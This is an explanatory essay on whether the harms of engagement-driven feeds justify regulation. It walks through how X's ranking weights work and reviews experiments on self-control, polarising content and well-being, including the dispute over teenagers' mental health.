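# Whether the harms of the attention economy justify regulating personalisation and ranking systems

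## How ranking systems turn attention into revenue

The attention economy is the set of markets in which firms compete for people's time and attention and earn money from it, mostly by selling advertising. It includes social media feeds and video apps, and chatbots that adapt their replies to each user raise related questions. Most feeds rely on a ranking system, also called a recommender system, which is software that scores the available items to determine which ones a user sees and in what order. Critics argue that these systems keep people on a service for longer than is good for them, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United States are debating whether and how to regulate them. Any rule has to act on a particular part of the system, so it helps to understand the parts first.

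### Attention as a scarce resource

The idea that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it goes back to "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon. Its best-known line is "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon led up to it with a story about a neighbour's pet rabbits, which eat lettuce, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints both the line and the story.

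Simon concluded that people need a way to allocate attention efficiently among too many sources, in the passage that appears in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015). On that view, a ranking system is part of the remedy. Someone who follows several hundred accounts and has twenty minutes cannot read everything, and the newest posts may not be the ones they most want to see. Few critics of feeds want to abolish selection. They object to its goal when the firm doing the selecting earns more the longer people stay.

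### From minutes to money

A free service sells advertisers the chance to appear on its users' screens. Roughly:

advertising revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Suppose a million people each spend 30 minutes a day on an app and see one ad a minute. That makes 30 million ad views, and at $5 per thousand views the app earns $150,000 a day. If the same people stay for 36 minutes, it earns $180,000 without adding users or raising prices. Real revenue does not rise in exact proportion to time spent, since tired users may ignore the later ads and advertisers may bid less for them. But longer use also gives the firm more data about each person, which helps it target ads and charge more for them.

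Time spent on a platform can grow without a matching growth in users. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) reported figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that the time Americans spent on X, formerly Twitter, rose by almost 40% from around July 2026. The number of active users stayed fairly stable until November, when daily users rose by about 8%. Time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok barely changed over the same period. The firm's analyst, Moses Sternstein, found that neither the World Cup, geopolitical tension nor the US elections alone could explain the pattern, and he did not rule out a fault in the data, so the figures are weak evidence of what part ranking played.

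A randomised experiment gives better evidence that ranking increases use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement, the industry's word for measurable use such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits.

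### How a feed is put together

X publishes much of the code behind its main feed, For You. X (2026) described how the feed works in a document released with the May 2026 version. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough on a personal blog, covers the larger August release, and its author used AI to help read the code. Other large platforms follow the same broad design, but the details here are specific to X.

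When someone opens the feed, the software first fetches their recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects recent posts from those accounts and adds posts from strangers. To find these, a model converts the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into another list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The software adds the posts with the highest totals to the candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked. In the August code, the software starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

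X uses a neural network adapted from Grok, the chatbot model of its sister company xAI, to estimate how likely a user is to take various actions on each post. The May document lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing and lingering, as well as unwelcome ones such as muting the author or reporting the post. By August the list had grown to about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

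**Combining the predictions.** The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that X chooses, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Social Media Today reported the same values for replies and copied links. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that the particular viewer will take that action, so rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. A 0.01% chance of a report lowers a score by about 0.023, roughly what a 5% chance of a like adds. Some users misread the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

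X often revises these weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with an AI model, listed the values for early December 2026 as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", the button for rejecting a post. In August the weight for "not interested" was −43.2. Relative to a like, the penalty fell slightly, from 86 times the weight to 79 times, even though the penalty itself grew. Only such ratios affect the order of posts, because doubling every weight would double every score without changing their order.

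After adding up each post's score, the software makes several adjustments. It cuts the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its value and multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It may also move one post from a little-known author up to around fifteenth place to test how people respond. Ads are added last. The August code separates out the posts that advertisers would accept next to their ads and places ads among them, which can change the order again. None of the fifteen predictions in the May list is of an amount of money. Revenue affects the ranking through the placement of ads and, less visibly, through the weights the company chooses.

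The software adds each user's responses to the history it uses next time, which affects both the posts it considers and what the model predicts about them. Engineers also train the model on many users' records, so it learns from measurable reactions to posts the system chose to show. X collects some signs of dissatisfaction through the "not interested" button and an occasional survey in the feed, but time remains an important target. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that Musk, X's owner, was promising models that better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading.

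### Two posts and a change of weights

A post's ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each predicted action. In an example with invented numbers, a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's provocative remark about politics. The model predicts how likely the user is to take each of three actions, weighted 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −5 for "not interested".

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 5 |
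|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Stranger's remark | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

With the original weights, the photo scores (1 × 0.30) + (10 × 0.02) − (5 × 0.01) = 0.45. The remark scores 0.10 + 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.65 and ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like the photo and five times as likely to reject the remark. If the company halves the reply weight to 5, the photo scores 0.35 and the remark 0.25, so the photo ranks first even though the user and the software's data are the same. The order switches at a reply weight of about 6.7.

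X has made a change of this kind. In August 2026 its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that draw attention by making people angry, since an angry reply counted as a reply. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Bier said that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts and that ragebait had fallen sharply. The increase in the code is smaller. For original posts between people who follow each other, it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. In the invented example, a fourfold reply weight for the friend alone would raise the photo's score to 1.05, well above the remark's. Ragebait on X may not have fallen, however, as Engadget's writer had not noticed a decline.

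Published weights do not fully show how a system ranks posts. When Twitter first released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* called the release a big deal but noted that the code could not show how much a given boost changed a post's reach. That depends on the user and the post, and only the company could measure it, by running experiments on its own users. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* raised a similar doubt about the newer code, because Grok's role in setting priorities remains unclear. The formula multiplies each weight by a prediction and adds the results, so an inspector who had only the weights could not calculate a post's score.

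### What a rule could target

A law might target the personal data used to make the predictions. EU law uses the word "profiling" for the automated processing of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Without a profile, the software could still sort posts by date or overall popularity. A non-profiled feed may still favour provocation if it ranks posts by their average number of replies.

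A law might instead address the ranking objective, meaning what the score rewards. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to raise predicted engagement. Without restricting the data a company uses, a rule against it could require different weights, as in the example, or require the company to give some weight to users' survey answers.

Lawmakers can regulate interface features separately from ranking systems. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have paused. Both work with any ranking, including a chronological one. Lawmakers often call such features "addictive design", though researchers and companies dispute whether "addictive" is the right word.

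Finally, a legislature could address the business model by restricting or taxing targeted advertising. This could weaken the incentive to hold people's attention, but it is uncertain by how much, because subscription services also gain when people form a habit and keep paying.

A firm that loses one of these tools can rely more on another. If a law banned autoplay, a video app could give more weight to predicted viewing time in its rankings.

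### Three legal routes

Consumer protection law forbids businesses from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. Unfair practices are those the law forbids because of their effect on consumers, even when nobody has said anything false. Authorities usually enforce the law case by case, after a product has reached the market.

Design mandates require or forbid a product feature or ranking method, or specify its default setting. They apply in advance to every firm they cover, so an authority does not have to prove that a particular product misled or injured anyone.

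Competition law restrains agreements, mergers and conduct by powerful firms that weaken competition. It affects feeds indirectly, by making it easier for rivals to offer something better and for users to leave. One way to do this is through interoperability, which lets people communicate with users of another service or move data there.

The same feature can be regulated by more than one route. For example, a consumer authority could challenge autoplay as an unfair practice, or a legislature could require companies to turn it off by default.

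### The case for regulation

The argument for regulating these systems comes down to four claims:

1. Ranking systems and the features around them hold attention beyond what users would choose on reflection.
2. This causes material harm.
3. Users and markets do not correct it.
4. Some rule reduces the harm at an acceptable cost to usefulness, privacy and speech.

The claim that people stay on a service longer than they would choose requires evidence of a gap between what they do there and what they would want for themselves when they think about it. Long hours of use are not enough, because people also gladly spend long hours on novels and football. There is some evidence of a gap, including a study of X that 404 Media described in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but a gap could still be trivial. Lost sleep or worse mental health across millions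 of people would be a strong reason for a law, unlike an evening that someone mildly regrets. Harm to people other than the user could also justify a rule, even if every user were content.

Objections to paternalism are strongest against the claim that the harms won't be corrected without regulation. Adults can delete an app, turn off its notifications or move to a competitor, and a company that annoys its users has reason to improve. If those responses work, the law has little to add. Supporters of regulation reply that habits are hard to break alone, and that network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join, make leaving difficult. Freedom of choice is also a weaker argument against regulating products that children use.

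Even someone who accepts all of this could reasonably oppose a particular rule. A ban on profiling may protect privacy but leave people with a feed they find useless. Special protection for children may require a service to check everyone's age, which reduces privacy, and a rule about the order of posts may interfere with speech. The more harm a rule would do, the stronger the evidence it needs. Fairly modest evidence of harm could justify requiring an off switch for autoplay, while a ban on personalised ranking would need much more.

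## When holding attention departs from what users want

Someone who means to be asleep by midnight opens a video app at half past eleven and puts the phone down at one. The company records ninety minutes of viewing, but from that figure alone it can't tell whether she enjoyed the videos, whether she would have chosen them that afternoon, or whether she has been trying for weeks to stop. The claim that ranking systems hold attention for longer than users would choose on reflection depends on telling these possibilities apart, and the words for them are easy to confuse.

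| Term | Meaning | What might count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Measurable use | Ninety minutes in the company's records |
| Revealed preference | What a person's choices imply they want, assuming that people choose what they value | She kept watching when she could have stopped |
| Stated preference | What a person says they want | She tells a survey that she wants fewer such videos |
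| Preference on reflection | What a person would choose with time to think and no temptation at hand | At noon she sets a limit for that night |
| Habit | Past use makes present use more likely | After a few weeks of using the app less, she still wants it less |
| Compulsive use | Carrying on despite wanting to stop | She tries to stop on several nights and fails |
| Clinical addiction | A disorder involving impaired control and continued use despite harm | A clinician's diagnosis under a recognised manual |

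Nobody can directly observe what people would prefer on reflection. Surveys and choices made in advance are stand-ins, and both can mislead. For example, people may say in a survey that they want documentaries because it sounds better than wanting gossip. People can also be content with a habit, as most people who read a newspaper at breakfast are.

### The argument from choice

Economists usually work out what people want from what they choose. The case that long use is good for users takes the same approach:

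1. Users choose to open an app and can close it at any moment.
2. People who choose one option over another value it more.
3. No regulator or researcher knows better than the user what an hour is worth to that user.
4. So a feed that leads people to stay longer is giving them more of what they value.

The point about outsiders' ignorance is strong, since a regulator who thinks video clips are a waste of time may just have different tastes. The inference from what people choose to what they value is weaker, because the same person can choose differently depending on when she decides.

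Present bias means giving immediate rewards more weight than one would endorse when planning ahead. Suppose another half hour of video brings a viewer 10 units of enjoyment tonight and 14 units of tiredness tomorrow, and she counts anything that is not immediate at 60% of its value. At noon neither is immediate, so she weighs 6 units of enjoyment against 8.4 of tiredness and plans to stop at midnight. At midnight the enjoyment counts in full, so she weighs 10 against 8.4 and keeps watching, although she has learned nothing new about the video or about tomorrow.

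Both decisions are hers, so appealing to her choices cannot settle which one shows what she values. A defender of revealed preference could say that the midnight decision is better informed, because at noon she has forgotten how pleasant the videos are. That may be true of some people, but it is harder to maintain about someone who pays for a tool that will stop her at midnight, since paying is also a choice. The reply from present bias can therefore use people's choices, the kind of evidence economists themselves use, and does not need to rest on surveys.

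### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what happens when a company overlooks this conflict. They open with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may take this as a request for more and refill the bowl just when the guest hopes it will go away. The model assumes the company wants only to make its users happy but sees only what they do, so greed does not cause the problem.

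In the model an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, who sees a series of items. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. The authors call p the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. W is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere. Once interest runs out, every further item costs the user W and brings nothing. On average:

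items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the left-hand term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the right-hand term covers the overrun. If the net value would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app. With W = 1 and v = 1.5, four versions of a feed compare as follows.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Net value |
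|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |

On the original feed the user views 10 items and gains 0.5 from each. Raising p to 0.75 adds 0.75/0.25 = 3 items that she does not want, which reduce her total gain from 5 to 2. She stays 30% longer, but the visit is worth 60% less to her. Making the content interesting for longer also produces a session of 13 items, but that change benefits her. A company that tested both changes and looked only at session length would see no difference. If it kept raising p, sessions would grow until p passed about 0.833, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey".

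Moreishness can benefit the user, because gripping content is often better content. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p. At p = 0.5 the net value is 6, higher than the 5 she gets with no moreishness, and at p = 0.75 it is back to 5. A rule against moreish content would therefore remove some things people are glad to have. Time spent can also be a poor guide to value without any temptation, as when someone has to sit through a long series of instructional videos because the feed did not offer the short one that would have answered the question.

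Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, which a defender of the midnight decision would reject. They also assume that users have accurate expectations, so users never open an app that will on average leave them worse off. Real users may be worse at forecasting. The model shows that a well-meaning company could mistake overuse for satisfaction, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

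### How much use people would rather avoid

The best measurement comes from a randomised experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), reported in *Digital Addiction*. They defined addiction as habit formation, in which use today raises demand tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Between March and July 2020, 1,938 people completed the study. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

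To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and over the next three weeks 12 minutes a day less. If the payments had only led people to postpone their scrolling, use should have returned to normal or risen above it.

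To measure self-control, they gave a separately drawn 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most users could not immediately override a limit. Limits were optional, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from choice, because someone who uses an app exactly as much as she wants has no reason to pay for a tool that limits her use.

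The study's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, is an estimate from a model. Cutting use today also weakens the habit that drives use tomorrow, so the long-run effect of removing self-control problems should exceed the 22 minutes a day that the researchers observed. They estimate it at 48 minutes. That estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade, though most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects. A cautious reader can rely on the measured 16% and treat the 31% as a plausible extrapolation.

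People also vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) reported that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. The assumption that people use what they value is therefore roughly right for many of these users but badly wrong for others.

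The estimate could be too high or too low. The surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. The sample was not representative of American adults, although weighting it to resemble them increased the estimate. It included nobody under 18, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across the large platforms. The study also counted browser use as social media use, although people do many other things in a browser.

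People can overuse apps and still benefit greatly from them overall. In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost users $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. If those figures are even roughly right, abolishing the apps would be a poor remedy, though a cheap rule that could recover the $20 billion would still be valuable.

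The researchers did not vary how any feed ranked posts, so nobody can attribute the 31% to ranking. Some of it would probably remain with a chronological feed, since people also check messages and news too often. To isolate the role of ranking, researchers have to compare what a ranking system selects with what users say they want.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

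Overall, people rated the posts that the ranking selected 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest posts, a very small difference. But the political posts it selected were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and people rated them 0.18 standard deviations lower.

For the feed as a whole, the finding only weakly supports the claim that ranking works against users. It is more telling alongside Twitter's internal experiments, cited by Milli and colleagues, in which the engagement-based feed increased the time people spent on the service. Gauthier and colleagues later found higher engagement on the algorithmic feed too. If extra time were a good guide to extra value, we would expect ratings to improve by more than 0.06.

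The researchers also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty posts by that person's answers. The new top ten contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But most of the change came from removing posts by the other side, and attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore please its users while showing them fewer opposing views.

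A rating of a single post may reflect tiredness or a wish to look good to the researchers. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead studied people's broader values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to identify which of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, each post expressed, and compared these with the values users said they held.

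The accounts people chose to follow matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, the values the ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

These results fit those of Milli and colleagues and suggest a cause. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to express values they shared. This was much less true of the posts they replied to, and Democrats on average replied to posts that expressed values contrary to their own. Since X's formula gives a reply far more weight than a like, arguing with a post may bring more posts of the same kind. Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test, and it rests on few observations, because replies made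 up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. The measure is also limited, since a person who cares deeply about peace may want to read about a war.

In a two-month experiment that Northwestern University (2026) reported in May, researchers compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and with a feed that lowered the rank of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. The third feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content without reducing how much they enjoyed the platform. At least some of what engagement-based ranking promotes therefore seems to add little that users value.

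Together these studies make the claim credible for political content on X. They provide little evidence about video apps, where the most important ranking signal is probably viewing time rather than replies.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Critics of regulation object that the debate uses a medical term, addiction, without medical evidence. In November 2026, after the European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act, Patrick Grady, head of European tech at the technology think tank ITIF, called "addictive design" a "made-up category" (ITIF, 2026). Grady argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the features in question cause addiction. If addictive features are defined as those that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, Grady asked, are books and television addictive too?

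Grady is right about the diagnosis. Neither the American DSM-5-TR nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11, the two main diagnostic manuals, lists social media addiction as a disorder of its own. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*, a study of Omani schools, acknowledges this. But the manuals do allow for addiction to a behaviour, since the DSM-5 includes gambling disorder and the WHO recognises gaming disorder.

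Without a diagnosis, researchers often use questionnaires, which can produce alarming numbers. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a pooled estimate from 51 studies that 18.4% of university students are addicted to social media. Many such questionnaires adapt the symptoms of substance addiction. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) warn that relying on this resemblance alone risks treating normal behaviour as an illness. For example, someone may think about Instagram a great deal because they run a shop on it.

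Calling excessive use an addiction may do some harm. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* describes research by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood on 1,204 American adults, which suggests that most excessive use comes from habit and that users overestimate how addicted they are. According to Nature Asia (2025), thinking of their use as an addiction led people to blame themselves and the platform more, and the researchers would like policymakers and journalists to use the term more selectively.

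This doesn't refute the claim about attention, because researchers can measure a self-control problem without diagnosing anyone. Allcott and colleagues found that people will pay for limits on their use, and that use falls when they get them. Governments don't usually wait for a diagnosis before regulating consumer products. Lenders, for example, have to follow rules even though few people who regret taking out a loan have a disorder. Grady's objection is strong against a law that claims to prevent a disease, but much weaker against one that aims to help people stick to their own plans.

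The point about books and television is harder to dismiss, because hours of use alone can't show that use is "excessive". Allcott and colleagues concede in their brief that telling addictive features from merely engaging ones is a key challenge. They suggest treating a feature as addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment.

### A novel, a streak and autoplay at midnight

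A reader who means to stop at eleven but finishes a thriller at two has broken her plan and will be tired at work, so a definition based on excessive use might well include the book. But if the bookshop had offered her a duller edition the day before, one that was easier to put down, she would almost certainly have refused it. The advance-choice test would therefore class the thriller as merely engaging, which answers ITIF's example as long as the law adopts something like that test.

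A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used an app and resets to zero after a missed day. In a language app, it puts pressure on the user, possibly by making her anxious about losing the count. But someone who wants to learn Spanish and knows she will feel lazy by evening may choose the streak because of that pressure. For her, it serves the same purpose as the time limits in the experiment, except that it encourages use. A year later, she may no longer want to learn but still complete the easiest lesson just before midnight to protect the streak. If asked in advance, she might now prefer not to have it. Whether a feature passes the test can therefore depend on the user and change over time.

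Autoplay after midnight is the strongest candidate of the three. When a video ends, the viewer has a chance to remember that she wanted to sleep, but autoplay starts the next one. In the two-selves model, the session continues without a decision that the reflective self might have made. Many people might turn autoplay off for the night if asked at noon. The same people might want it on while they cook or listen to a lecture series, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that its effects depend on the content it serves, just as refilling a bowl matters more with chips than with salad.

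A company could test whether autoplay keeps users watching when they don't want to by asking a random group at noon whether it should run that night, applying their answers, and asking a few weeks later whether they wanted to keep the arrangement. If most turned autoplay off and were glad they had, that would show that running it at night departs from what those users want.

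## What experiments show about harm

Advocates who justify a law by harm need evidence that using the product makes people's lives materially worse, and that the part the law would change is responsible. Public debate often skips the second requirement. A student who deletes Instagram gives up its ranking, but also her friends' photos, messages from strangers, advertisements and notifications. If she feels better a month later, nobody can tell which of these made the difference.

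What an experiment can show therefore depends on what the researchers changed.

| What researchers change | What stays the same | What a difference between groups can show |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a whole service | The person's other apps and habits | The effect of having the service instead of whatever replaces it |
| The ranking | The service, its users and its features | The effect of one way of ordering posts compared with another |
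| One feature, such as autoplay | The service and its ranking | The effect of that feature |

Results do not carry over from one row to another. Even strong evidence that a service harms people would not show that a chronological feed would help them, because the harm might come from private messages. Most of the large experiments have changed either people's access to a service or how it ranks content.

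### Giving up a whole service

In an early large experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and compared them with users who kept theirs (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Among roughly 1,600 people, deactivation improved an index of well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. It also made participants' political views less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

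Two of those economists then helped lead a far larger study with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave for $25 a week. They paid a random 27% to stay away for the six weeks before the election and the rest for only the first of those weeks. The results therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away. Because both groups quit for a time, their expectations of the study probably differed less than is usual in such trials.

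Participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of all three, the longer break from Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and the longer break from Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result is less certain because, once the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, it missed the significance threshold they had set in advance.

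A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move someone in the middle from above 50% of people to above 52.4%. The average effect across the two experiments is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues also cite a review of 419 trials in which psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, about five times the effect of five more weeks without Facebook.

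The researchers tracked app use for about a quarter of participants. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. For those who left Instagram, total time did not measurably fall. The study therefore mostly compares using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps. If TikTok and YouTube were just as harmful, the researchers would have found almost no effect from leaving Facebook or Instagram.

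The sample was also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study. It excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to quit, perhaps including the people who find quitting hardest.

Smaller trials tend to report larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a June 2026 preprint and the newest meta-analysis, pools 35 studies with 7,160 participants. Most participants were of college age, and most had their social media use restricted for one to three weeks. The pooled improvement was 0.22 standard deviations for symptoms of depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for well-being. The improvement in depression is more than five times the 0.039 that Allcott and colleagues found for feeling depressed after people left Facebook.

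Part of the gap may be real, since many trials restrict several services at once, which leaves fewer substitutes. Part may come from expectations, because volunteers know they are taking a break and may hope to feel better. Journals may also be more likely to publish trials that find a benefit, though this probably does not explain the whole gap. In *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, another meta-analysis, correcting for publication bias lowered the pooled effect on depression only from 0.28 to 0.25.

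Other reviewers found less. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers only trials in which people gave up social media completely. It found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, whether the break lasted a day or nearly a month, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. Limiting use may work better than stopping completely, but the evidence for that is also thin. When researchers asked young adults to keep to 30 minutes a day, most did not. Those who cut back improved no more than people who carried on as usual, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*.

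Reviewers also disagree about whether longer breaks help more. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues grouped the same experiments by length of break in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. Breaks of under a week made people feel worse (by 0.175), and longer ones made them feel better (by 0.156). That pattern would fit a short period of craving followed by a benefit. The June 2026 meta-analysis also links longer breaks to larger effects on depression, but the two reviews described before Ferguson's found no such link.

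Most of the evidence suggests that leaving has a small average benefit, probably between a few hundredths and two-tenths of a standard deviation. The June 2026 preprint makes a much stronger claim, estimating that a worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That estimate extrapolates to the whole world from short trials, mostly of students, whose results varied widely.

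### The dispute over teenagers

The most prominent debate is about people who were too young to take part in almost all of these experiments. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* that social media and smartphones caused much of the rise in mental illness among teenagers in the 2010s. His critics include the psychologists Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, and Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge.

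Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, distinguish the question of whether social media products are reasonably safe for teenagers now from the question of whether they caused the decline in teenage mental health that began over a decade ago. A case for regulation depends only on the first question, because if Instagram harms fifteen-year-olds today, a government has reason to act even if the earlier rise in depression had other causes. Proof that social media harmed teenagers in 2013 would not settle whether today's products do.

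Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Haidt and Rausch prefer a study of 10,904 British fourteen-year-olds, in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the same data can show an effect that looks large or small depending on which kind of figure is reported.

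Suppose that 60 of 200 girls who are heavy users are depressed (30%), as are 90 of 600 lighter users (15%). Heavy users then have twice the risk, yet heavy use explains less than 3% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most of the depressed girls are not heavy users. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, it would account for 30 of the 150 cases, which is enough to matter for public health. The small share of variation explained is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a harm.

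Haidt and Rausch also object that critics combine different outcomes. Their main example is a meta-analysis of 226 studies in which social media use had almost no correlation with a broad measure of well-being (0.01), but correlations of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. It is reasonable to look at anxiety and depression separately because they were the concern from the start, especially among girls, although anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find a strong result by chance.

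These correlations don't show that platform use caused the depression. In the example, the 30 extra cases might be girls who went online more because they were already unhappy, or girls who were bullied by classmates and then slept badly and scrolled more. Odgers has argued that young people with existing problems use the platforms more, or use them differently.

Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can help establish whether heavy social media use or poor mental health came first. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, and they argue that the studies Odgers cited do not support the view that the effect runs only from symptoms to use. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large review that also linked social media to worse outcomes. However, a large study of pupils in Greater Manchester,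 discussed in Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*, found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later.

Even if heavier scrolling came before depression, it might not be the cause, because a breakup could lead to more scrolling this month and depression the next. Using the data from their election study, Allcott and colleagues calculated what they would have concluded without random assignment. Comparisons between people and comparisons of the same people over time both gave wrong estimates. The errors went in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. The participants were adults, but the finding is a reason to distrust correlational studies, including those that suggest little harm.

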